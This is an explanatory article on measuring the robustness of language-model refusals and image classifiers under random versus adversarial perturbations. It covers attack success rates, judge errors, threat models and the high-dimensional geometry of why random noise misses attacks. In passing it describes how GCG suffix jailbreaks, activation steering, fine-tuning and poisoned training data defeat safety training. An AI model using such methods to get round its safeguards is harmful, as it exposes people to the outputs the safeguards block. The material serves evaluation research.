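# Average-case and worst-case perturbation as measures of robustness in AI alignment evaluation

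## What it means to perturb a model and measure its safety

In AI safety testing, a perturbation is a change made to a model, its input or its training data to see whether the model's behaviour holds. Testers usually check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Developers train chatbots to refuse them as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. Some testers draw perturbations at random and report how the model does on average. Others search for the most damaging perturbation and report the result of that one. The same model often does well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, and a good result from random testing can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model will withstand attacks.

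### What there is to disturb

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Repeating this step builds up a reply. A very long list of numbers, called the weights, determines what the function computes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of robustness research, writes a network as f_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights and x for the input, and breaks it into layers. Each layer uses its own share of the weights to combine numbers from earlier layers into a new list of numbers, called activations, which it passes on. The model computes new activations for every token, but the weights stay fixed from one request to the next.

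A model's weights come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as a stage in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Safety training happens at this stage. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good conduct, or reward the replies that people prefer, until it declines requests for, say, a phishing website. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. Because refusal depends on the same weights as the model's other abilities, any change to the weights may also affect refusal.

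A perturbation can therefore enter through the weights, the activations, the input, or the training data that determined the weights. Ordinary causes or an attacker can perturb any of these.

The most common everyday cause of changes to a model's weights is quantization, which rounds them to save memory. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of sixteen values. The developer's safety tests usually covered only the original model. An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

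Rounding also affects activations, because many systems compute them at low precision. A hostile user who runs the model on their own machine can also add a chosen list of numbers to the activations during computation, which is called steering. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) builds attacks of this kind and finds that subtle changes to the activations get past safety training. Undirected disturbances also do some harm. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that quantization, random noise on the weights and random noise on the activations all made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and that stronger disturbances did more damage.

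Users change a model's input whenever they mistype or reword a question. An attacker can also change it with a jailbreak, a prompt written or computed to make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. One well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly replaces them with others that make an affirmative reply more likely.

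Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that the human judgments used in training vary and contain errors. It also reports that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off.

### How testers score refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model complies with, so a lower rate is safer. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate is the share of goals an attacker achieves, not the share of attacks that work. If fifty attempts at one request produce a single harmful reply, a tester may record that request as a complete success. Testers also use this kind of score when no one has attacked the model itself. Kaya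 gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, which complied with 45.0% of them in its original form and 34.8% after 4-bit rounding. The rounding made the model safer by this measure, but the rounded model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

Measuring safety requires a judge to decide which replies count as compliance. The simplest judge is a keyword filter, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts every reply without one as a success for the attacker. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that such filters often misjudge. A model may apologise and then comply, or refuse in words that are not on the list. In some experiments the method fails outright. In one of Kaya's tests, the experimenter wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and left the model to continue, so the model had not written the part of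 the reply where a keyword filter looks for a refusal.

Most testers now use a judge model, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and gives a verdict. Judge models both miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. In the test with the prewritten opening, Kaya's judge found harm in 21.1% of the replies of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where human labels implied 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that a length limit cut off just as they began to comply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite error. It reported attacks on four models and collected 6,642 human labels on replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. On these replies, the accuracy of other widely used judges often fell close to chance, and part of the reported success of many attacks came from harmless replies that a judge had marked as harmful. Because the sample held only flagged replies,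 the result describes the hard cases that attacks produce and is weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary traffic.

The effect on the score follows from a short formula in Chouldechova and colleagues. Let α be the true rate of compliance, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

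In one illustration, two models each comply half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured compliance rates are still 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

The number of tries matters at least as much. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%. The winner had the best of 392 replies to each request, and GCG had one. They also reran 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak at all, on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. An earlier study had reported 31% compliance from a single reply to each; with fifty replies each, sampled at a setting that makes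 the output very random, the rate was 83%. (Many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, so neither number says much about how dangerous the model is.)

The same arithmetic applies to the judge. Suppose a model refuses every time and the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a hundred, independently. With 392 tries per request, the judge will still report at least one success for about 98% of requests. Searching for the model's worst reply also tends to find the judge's mistakes, so a worst-case test needs a more accurate judge than an average-case test does, or a human check on the replies the search finds.

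### Threat models

A score under attack means little unless the tester states the threat model: what the attacker can change, by how much, with what knowledge and in how many tries. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities (such as control over the training data, the model or the inputs) and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system completely, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries and read the answers, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Few real attackers know everything, but NIST explains that researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

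Reports most often leave out or blur the number of attempts an attacker gets. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure would mean something quite different if the number of attempts were left out.

Random testing has no attacker, but the tester still needs to state explicitly which probability distribution the perturbations are drawn from. A claim that a model is "robust to noise" is incomplete without the type and amount of noise.

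### Size and direction

To compare a random perturbation with a hostile one fairly, a tester has to make them the same size, which requires some geometry. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. A model's weights form one very long vector, and its activations at a given layer and token form a much shorter one. A perturbation of either is also a vector, which lists the amount to add to each entry.

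The usual measure of a vector's length is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5. The models produced by all perturbations up to a chosen length form a ball-shaped neighbourhood around the original model. Text has no such natural measure of length, so testers who perturb inputs often count changed characters or added tokens.

The cosine measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, while that of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0.

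The activations of real models have thousands of dimensions, and their weights have billions or trillions, far too many to picture. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports activation vectors of 4,096 numbers for Meta's model with 8 billion weights and 16,384 for the one with 405 billion. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as by far the biggest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. Moonshot's model card for the model lists 2.8 trillion weights and activation vectors of 7,168 numbers.

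Kaya's experiment shows that a perturbation's size is not enough to predict its effect. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding shifted the behaviour of two of three small models, then built other perturbations of the same size, some by shuffling the rounding error and some from random noise. Individually, these moved compliance up or down by as much as several points, but their average effect was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of the real rounding error, which kept its length the same but made its cosine with the original −1, the estimated shift also changed sign. Nobody had chosen the error's direction to do harm, yet the average over random directions did not predict its effect. Random noise is therefore not always a good model of everyday disturbances, even when no attacker is involved.

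### Two questions about one model

A tester can ask how often a disturbance makes a model fail, or whether any disturbance of a given size can make it fail. The answers can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

In a model with only two weights, a perturbation of length 1 can be described by its angle. Hypothetical model A refuses harmful requests at every angle except those within one degree of 73°, where it complies with all of them. If it scores 100 for safety where it refuses and 0 where it complies, its average score is 99.4, because it complies over only 2 degrees out of 360, and its lowest score is 0. Model B scores 90 at every angle, so its average and lowest scores are both 90. Model A is therefore safer than model B on average but less safe in the worst case.

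Random testing may not even reveal that A has a problem. A tester who tries 100 random bearings has a 57% chance of missing the bad arc every time and reporting a perfect record. An attacker who can work out which direction weakens the refusals can go straight to 73°. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, a far smaller share of directions comes close to any given bad one.

Researchers found this gap in image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture, well before anyone tested chatbots for it. NIST traces the attacks back to spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates the modern form to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's gradient (the direction in which its output changes fastest) to compute changes to an input that would fool it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that random noise fools most image classifiers only when there is a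 lot of it, but that virtually any picture has some tiny, carefully chosen change that alters its label. NIST recounts that defences often worked against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Researchers working on language models adopted both worst-case and average-case perturbation. GCG is a gradient attack adapted to text, and testers of aligned models also add random noise to the weights and average the results. Scoring is harder than it was for classifiers, because a chatbot's reply needs a judge, which can make mistakes, while a classifier's label can simply be compared with the correct one. Attacks on images were also roughly limited in size, since the change was usually meant to go unnoticed. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot on their own computer doesn't need to hide the change, so testers have to choose a size limit and justify it.

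## Average, most-case and worst-case robustness defined

Let δ be a perturbation and S(δ) the model's safety score under it, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model still refuses. A tester with many values of S needs to reduce them to one number, and there are three main ways to do this.

Average-case robustness is the expected score when the tester draws δ from a stated probability distribution P:

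E[S(δ)], with δ drawn from P.

Most-case robustness is the probability that the score reaches a threshold t, which the tester chooses:

Pr[S(δ) ≥ t], with δ drawn from P.

Worst-case robustness is the lowest score that any perturbation in a stated set Δ produces:

min S(δ), over all δ in Δ.

The average and the most-case probability both depend on P, while the worst case depends only on which perturbations are in Δ. In the worst case, a perturbation that random testing would almost never find therefore counts as much as any other.

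### Ten perturbations and three verdicts

Suppose only ten perturbations exist, all equally likely, and a tester tries each on three invented models. The threshold for acceptable safety is 80.

| Model | Scores under the ten perturbations | Mean | Share scoring 80 or more | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 on numbers 1 to 8, 40 on 9 and 10 | 88 | 80% | 40 |
| D | 82 on numbers 1 to 9, 0 on 10 | 73.8 | 90% | 0 |
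| E | 75 on all ten | 75 | 0% | 75 |

Model C is the safest on average, D in most cases and E in the worst case.

The result of each measure also depends on the tester's choices. If perturbations 9 and 10 each come up a quarter of the time and the other eight share the remaining half, C's mean drops to 70 and D's to 61.5, so E has the best average. The lowest scores don't change. If the tester instead removes perturbation 10, D's lowest score rises from 0 to 82, and D becomes the safest model in the worst case. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 75 raises E's share from 0% to 100%. Kaya's comparison of rounding error with random noise is a real example of how much the choice of distribution matters.

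When the score covers many requests, the tester also has to say whether one perturbation applies to all of them. A change to the weights applies to every request, but an attacker who changes the input can choose a different change for each. For example, each of two suffixes might break the model's refusal of a different harmful request and fail on the other. An attacker who must use one suffix for both requests gets the model to comply with only one, while an attacker who can choose a suffix for each gets it to comply with both. Worst-case scores for input perturbations usually assume a separate choice for each request, which can lower the robustness score but never raise it.

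The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses "average-case robustness" for the probability that a classifier keeps its answer when noise disturbs the input, which is a most-case measure in the terms above. Average-case and most-case measures coincide when the score can only be 0 or 1, because the mean of zeros and ones is the share of ones. They differ when the score has values in between, as it does for models C, D and E. Other researchers call the same probability "probabilistic robustness". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, include the distribution of perturbations in its definition.

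Most-case robustness nearly becomes worst-case robustness when the safe share reaches 100%, but the model can still fail at perturbations that have zero probability of being drawn. Suppose the two-weight model A complied with harmful requests only at exactly 73°, instead of anywhere within one degree of it. A random angle has zero probability of being exactly 73°, so the model's average score would be 100 and its safe share 100%, but its lowest score would still be 0.

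Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has the opposite problem. It has no maximum size, so its range almost always includes a perturbation large enough to break the model, which makes the worst case over the whole range uninformative. A tester who wants a useful worst case has to set a maximum perturbation size.

### Between the mean and the maximum

Most work on robustness between the average and worst case comes from image classification. Researchers in that field usually measure loss, which increases as the model's answer gets more wrong, so the worst case is the maximum loss instead of the minimum score.

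Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both ends on one sliding scale. They raise the loss ℓ to a power q, average it over the perturbations and take the q-th root:

(E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q), with δ drawn from P.

At q = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As q grows, the largest losses dominate and the result approaches the maximum loss. If loss is 100 minus the score, model D has a loss of 18 on nine perturbations and 100 on one. The formula then gives 26.2 at q = 1, about 79 at q = 10 and about 98 at q = 100.

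Raising q gives more weight to rare failures. If the loss is L on a share p of perturbations and zero on the rest, the formula reduces to L × p^(1/q). For a failure that affects one perturbation in a million, the result is a millionth of L at q = 1, a quarter of L at q = 10 and 87% of L at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with perturbations drawn evenly from all changes of up to 0.03 per colour value. They compared three models: one with ordinary training, one trained on randomly perturbed images, and one with adversarial training, which uses the most damaging perturbations developers can find. The last column gives the loss under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in whichever direction raises the loss.

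| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained model does worst of the three on average but by far the best under attack. Its loss barely changes between q = 1 and q = 1,000, while the ordinary model's loss grows elevenfold. The model trained on random noise does best at q = 1 and q = 10, but under attack it does about ten times worse than the adversarially trained model.

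The intermediate measure is hard to estimate at high q. With 500 plain random draws, the estimate for the ordinary model at q = 1,000 was 1.216. The table's figure of 4.991 comes from a method that starts with random draws and gradually shifts towards high-loss perturbations, which it finds using the gradient. Estimating the measure at high q therefore requires some searching, and even with that searching, the result at q = 1,000 was far below what the PGD attack found.

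Plain sampling came much closer to the highest loss found when there were few things to vary. Rice and colleagues also flipped, rotated, rescaled and cropped images, which takes only a handful of numbers to describe. For these changes, plain sampling at q = 1,000 gave 3.865, about 69% of the highest loss they found (5.625). The corresponding figure was 7% for changes to individual colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

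The parameter q has no everyday meaning. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that there is no clear relationship between the value of q and how robust the resulting model is, which makes q hard to choose. The formula L × p^(1/q) links the two only if the tester already knows the size of the failing region, and testers usually don't.

They instead set a tolerance, ρ, and leave out the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. With ρ at 1%, a model passes on an image if it classifies at least 99% of the perturbed versions correctly. For losses that can take any value, they use the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ, which is a quantile of the loss. For safety scores, the equivalent is the score that all but a fraction ρ of perturbations reach.

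A quantile does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. With a tolerance of 10%, model D gets 82, and it would still get 82 if its score under perturbation 10 were 79 instead of 0. A tail average includes those cases by taking the mean score over a chosen share of the worst perturbations. Over the worst 10%, D's tail average is 0, and over the worst 20% it is 41, compared with 40 for C and 75 for E. Financial analysts have long used the same quantity, which they call conditional value-at-risk, to describe losses in bad years. Robey and colleagues train their models on the tail average because it is much easier to optimise than the quantile, and because a low tail average of the loss guarantees a low quantile.

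They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value:

| Training | Correct on randomly perturbed images | Images robust to 99% of perturbations | Correct under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training gave the best average and the best most-case result, and the model it produced was almost defenceless against an attacker. Being robust to 99% of perturbations on most images gave it no protection at all here, since it scored slightly below the ordinary model under attack. (On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same training did help, raising accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 26.03%, though adversarial training reached about 94%.)

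The case for probabilistic robustness is that defending against the worst case can greatly reduce accuracy. Robey and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting, where a linear classifier has to tell apart two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. For any tolerance above zero, the accuracy the classifier loses by becoming robust shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so in high dimensions it can be robust to almost all perturbations with little loss of accuracy. At a tolerance of exactly zero, the loss does not shrink. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from handling the last small fraction of perturbations, and accepting it may make little sense if those perturbations arise only by chance. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that many applications need to keep the risk of error below an acceptable level, not eliminate it. The argument fails against an attacker, who will look for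 the few perturbations that still cause errors.

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 222 image classifiers. Adversarial training usually also improved probabilistic robustness, often more than methods designed to improve it, but the reverse did not hold. The methods designed for probabilistic robustness were more accurate on undisturbed images, and their results carried over better from training images to new ones.

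Differences in accuracy on undisturbed images explain much of the apparent conflict with the results of Robey and colleagues, where probabilistic training beat adversarial training by six points on robustness to 99% of perturbations. The probabilistically trained model classified 93.82% of undisturbed images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 84.38%. Of the images each model classified correctly, roughly 94% were robust for the probabilistic model and 98% for the adversarial one, so the adversarial model lost a smaller share of its correct answers to noise.

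### Noise that leans towards an attack

The measures so far use a fixed distribution and differ in how they weigh its bad outcomes. Rossolini's *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) varies the distribution instead. An attack on a particular image gives a direction v of length 1. The tester generates Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the image's D colour values, adds κ times v, and rescales the sum to the allowed size. When κ is zero, the noise favours no direction. As κ grows, the noise turns towards v, and in the limit every draw is the attack itself. The directional perturbation risk is how often the model misclassifies the image with this noise added.

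The value of κ has to be large before the noise resembles the attack, because the random part has a length of about √D. The expected cosine between the noise and the attack direction is approximately

κ / √(D + κ²).

Rossolini uses κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point, which is about 19 for ImageNet photographs and about 7 for CIFAR-10. At that value the cosine is about 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.13 for CIFAR-10, so the noise is random except for a slight bias towards the attack. Rossolini describes this reference point as convenient and does not claim it is the best choice.

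On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, a 20-step PGD attack succeeded on 100% of the ImageNet photographs tested. Noise leaning towards its directions, at the reference value of κ, caused errors only 3.1% of the time. FGSM, a much simpler attack that takes a single step along the gradient, succeeded on 90.9% of images, but noise leaning towards its directions caused errors 14.4% of the time. Rossolini's own attack, which adds noise during the search to find broader regions of failure, succeeded on 99.5% of images, and noise leaning towards its directions caused errors 17.8% of the time.

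A strong attack therefore gives a poor estimate of the risk from noise. PGD finds very narrow regions where the model fails, and a perturbation in a slightly different direction misses them. FGSM searches less thoroughly and finds wider regions, which noise is more likely to hit. Even 700,000 unbiased random samples per image found far fewer errors than the attacks did.

Rossolini also ranked images by their risk under noise at different values of κ. For small κ, the ranking stayed close to the one under uniform noise, but the agreement fell sharply as κ rose. So an image that is easy to attack is not necessarily one that noise is likely to cause the classifier to get wrong. At low κ, the high-risk images were mostly ones the classifier was already unsure about. The risk for images it classified confidently stayed close to zero, although many of them were still vulnerable to attack.

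Rossolini is concerned that engineers who use attacks to judge how a system will cope with ordinary disturbances may end up too pessimistic. Someone worried about deliberate misuse could be too optimistic if they relied on noise tests, since an attack can work every time even when the risk under noise is only 3.1%. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so the percentages do not transfer to refusals in language models. The formula for the cosine does transfer, because it is purely geometric.

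### What a passed test proves

Average-case and worst-case tests differ in how much a tester can learn from a good result. The mean score over a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole distribution, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many repetitions. The tester can also say how large the error is likely to be. For scores between 0 and 100, the standard error of the mean is at most 50/√n for n independent draws, which is 5 points for 100 draws and half a point for 10,000.

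An attack gives no such estimate of the minimum, only an upper bound, since the true minimum may be lower than the score the attack reaches. If the attack succeeds and the judge has read the reply correctly, a harmful perturbation exists. If it fails, the tester knows only that this search, with this much computing time, did not find one. The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks, so a search that climbs from one starting point can stop at a minor peak, and its output doesn't show whether a higher one exists. More computing time and better methods can only lower the upper bound. This is why the defences that NIST described could look sound until a stronger attack broke them.

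Random draws can also serve as a crude attack, with the same limitation. The lowest score in a random sample is an upper limit on the true minimum, and usually a very loose one. Random draws work well for putting a limit on how common failures are.

Suppose a share p of all perturbations is safe, in the sense that the score stays above the threshold. The probability that n independent draws all turn out safe is p^n. If p were 90% or less, 44 draws would all be safe less than 1% of the time, because 0.9^44 is just under 0.01. A tester who gets 44 clean draws can therefore say with 99% confidence that over 90% of perturbations are safe. If the tester wants to allow for one failure, the plan needs 64 draws instead of 44. Stronger claims need many more:

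| Claim about the safe share | Clean draws needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 44 |
| Over 99% | 459 |
| Over 99.9% | 4,603 |
| Over 99.9999% | about 4.6 million |

As a rule of thumb, the number of draws needed is 4.6 divided by the share of failures the tester will tolerate. If each draw takes a minute to test on one machine, testing the first claim takes 44 minutes and testing the last takes nearly nine years.

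This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights in the model. Forty-four clean draws support the same claim for a model with two weights as for one with two trillion, so the method takes very little compute for large models. But the calculation doesn't show the shape of the failing region or how easily someone could find it. After 4.6 million clean draws, as many as one direction in a million may still be unsafe, and those directions could include every useful attack. Someone who can keep trying at random may also succeed eventually, even if the failing share is small.

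Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to a language model in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They added random noise to the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and scored it on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They report with 99% confidence that the safety score stays unchanged in over 90% of directions at a noise scale of 0.01, and in over 65% at a scale of 0.02.

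They used 100,000 draws and the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives an exact confidence bound for any mix of clean and failed draws. If every draw had been clean, the bound would have been about 99.995%. If it was just above 90%, close to 10,000 draws must have changed the score. With so many draws, "over 90%" is a precise estimate of a fairly modest level of robustness, and running more draws would not raise it much.

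Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 840, because its length is very nearly the standard deviation times the square root of the number of dimensions. Almost every draw has about this length, so the test gives little direct evidence about shorter or longer perturbations. The paper is also inconsistent about the noise scale in places. For one setting, the main text gives 0.003 and an appendix gives 0.03, so the 0.01 figure is worth checking against a rerun before relying on it.

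Chen and colleagues call the pattern along typical random directions the "most-case" landscape, and separately define a "soft" version of a safe region using the mean score. The two definitions can give different results for the same reason that models C and D swapped places in the invented example. The mean can stay high when a sizeable minority of directions fail, and severe enough failures can lower it even when a large share of directions pass.

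The test covers one distribution of noise and one set of requests. Further training and rounding change the weights in patterns that differ from this noise, so the 90% does not apply to them. It also does not limit the effect of a perturbation in the worst direction. Chen and colleagues searched for that direction too, and found that the model's performance drops abruptly at the same perturbation length as the random noise.

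## Why a random direction rarely resembles an attack

Rossolini tried 700,000 random perturbations on each image and still found far fewer errors than with the attacks. This gap comes mostly from the geometry of high-dimensional space and appears even in very simple models.

### The cosine shrinks as dimensions grow

Let v be a fixed unit vector in d dimensions, such as the direction an attacker would choose, and let u be a random unit vector. All orientations of u are equally likely, so we can rotate the coordinate axes until v lies along the first one without changing the distribution of u. The cosine between u and v is then the first entry of u.

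The squared entries of u add up to 1, because u has length 1:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1.

The entries of a uniformly random unit vector in d dimensions all follow the same distribution, and their squares sum to 1, so each squared entry averages 1/d. If one axis points along the attack, the entry on that axis is the cosine between the random direction and the attack. This cosine is negative as often as positive, and its typical size (the square root of its mean square) is 1/√d.

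If u is a uniformly random direction and v is the direction of an attack, the root-mean-square cosine similarity between them is 1/√d in d dimensions. This is 0.71 in two dimensions. Activation vectors in the smallest Llama 3 model have 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or about 0.016, so u and v are typically about 89 degrees apart.

Much larger cosines almost never occur. When d is large, the cosine closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d at 4,096, a cosine above 0.1 is more than 6.4 standard deviations from zero and has a probability of about 7 in 100 billion. A tester who tried one random direction a minute would take more than 20,000 years, on average, to find a direction with a cosine that large, and that direction would still be about 84 degrees from v.

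### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose a model becomes unsafe once a perturbation crosses some boundary. The boundary is flat, and its nearest point is at distance r in direction v. A perturbation of length t along u moves only t × cos towards the boundary, where cos is the cosine between u and v. It crosses when t × cos = r, which gives

t = r / cos.

For a typical cosine of 1/√d, that is r√d.

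Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never cross it, so researchers often count crossings in either direction along the line. Just under a third of random lines then cross the boundary within a distance of r√d, and half cross within about 1.5 r√d.

| What the tester perturbs | Dimensions (d) | √d |
|---|---|---|
| A CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B activations at one layer and token | 4,096 | 64 |
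| An ImageNet photograph (224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 388 |
| The weights of a 7-billion-weight model | 7 billion | 84,000 |
| The weights of Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.7 million |

The flatness assumption is doubtful for the last two rows, because a boundary would have to stay flat over a distance tens of thousands of times r.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same effect in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Let W be the length of the weight vector and d the number of inputs. A random change of length ε to the input vector typically shifts the prediction by εW/√d, while a change of the same length in the direction of the weights shifts it by εW. If W stays fixed as d grows, the typical shift from a random change approaches zero, while the shift from a change aligned with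 the weights stays at εW.

When the boundary is flat, the gradient points along v, so an attacker can find v with a single gradient calculation instead of billions of random draws.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a limit on how often noise crosses such a boundary. If the noise is spread evenly through a ball of radius L, the chance of crossing is at most

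½ × (1 − r²/L²)^(d/2).

When d is 4,096 and the noise is twice as long as the shortest attack, the limit is below 10⁻²⁵⁶. It rises to about 6 in 10 billion when the noise is ten times as long as the attack, 0.3% at twenty times, and 30% at sixty-four times.

They also compared attacks with noise on real classifiers. For each image whose label a gradient attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length. The noise columns show the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations changed the label.

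| Test images | Dimensions | Images open to attack | Noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

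(The first three rows are medians over classifiers that each separate two classes.)

Noise twice as long as the attack's perturbation almost never caused an error, but noise ten times as long did so much more often than a flat decision boundary would allow. On CIFAR-10, the flat-boundary model predicts that 2,000 draws would cause errors on fewer than one image in 30,000, but they caused errors on 40.6% of images. The attack may have been inefficient. If its perturbations were about 1.6 times longer than necessary, the noise was 16 times as long as the shortest successful perturbation, and the model would predict about 41%. Curved boundaries could also produce errors like these, and probably did on ImageNet, where the attack's perturbations would have had to be about ten times longer than necessary for inefficiency alone to explain the result.

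The same group trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images to see whether this closed the gap. Even large amounts of noise did little to reduce vulnerability to attack, and accuracy fell considerably.

None of this explains why r is small. Some theorists argue that in high dimensions almost every point must lie close to a boundary, but their proofs assume that the images of each class are spread fairly smoothly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption by shrinking the same photographs to several sizes, which changes the dimension but not the content. Attacks became easier as the dimension grew, but the images of each class also took up an exponentially shrinking share of the space, which breaks the assumption. Geometry is therefore a weaker explanation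 for why the boundary is close than for why noise misses it.

### Searching a small part of the space

Many attackers can search only some of the possible perturbations. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated how large a perturbation such an attacker needs. Their attacker chooses the best perturbation inside a random subspace of m dimensions, meaning all the combinations of m random directions.

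With a flat boundary, the best direction in the subspace is the projection of v onto it, which is the part of v that the subspace contains. Turning the axes again makes the subspace the first m coordinates, and v becomes a random vector of length 1. The projection keeps m of its d squared entries, so its squared length averages m/d. The cosine between v and the best available direction is therefore about √(m/d), and the attacker reaches the boundary at a distance of about

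r√(d/m).

An attacker who can search only m random directions out of d needs a perturbation about r√(d/m) long, where r is the length of the shortest successful one. With m = 1 this is the random case, r√d, and with m = d it is the full attack, r. Because of the square root, even a small search is surprisingly effective. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions, or 41 out of 4,096, can project the gradient onto them and cross the boundary at about 10r. The best of a million random draws from the full space would have a cosine of about 0.076 with the shortest attack and cross only at about 13r. A defence that blocks a random 99% of directions likewise makes the shortest attack only about ten times longer.

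The formula also holds for a gently curved boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature by the radius R of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where it bends most. A surface with radius R departs from a flat one by about t²/2R over a sideways distance t. When the attacker searches 1% of the dimensions, t is about 10r, so the boundary departs from flatness by about 50r²/R. For this to be at most a tenth of r, R must be at least 500r, which is roughly what the proof requires. An attacker who searches fewer dimensions has to move further to reach the boundary, so the boundary must be even flatter. For one random direction in 4,096 dimensions, R must be more than 20,000r.

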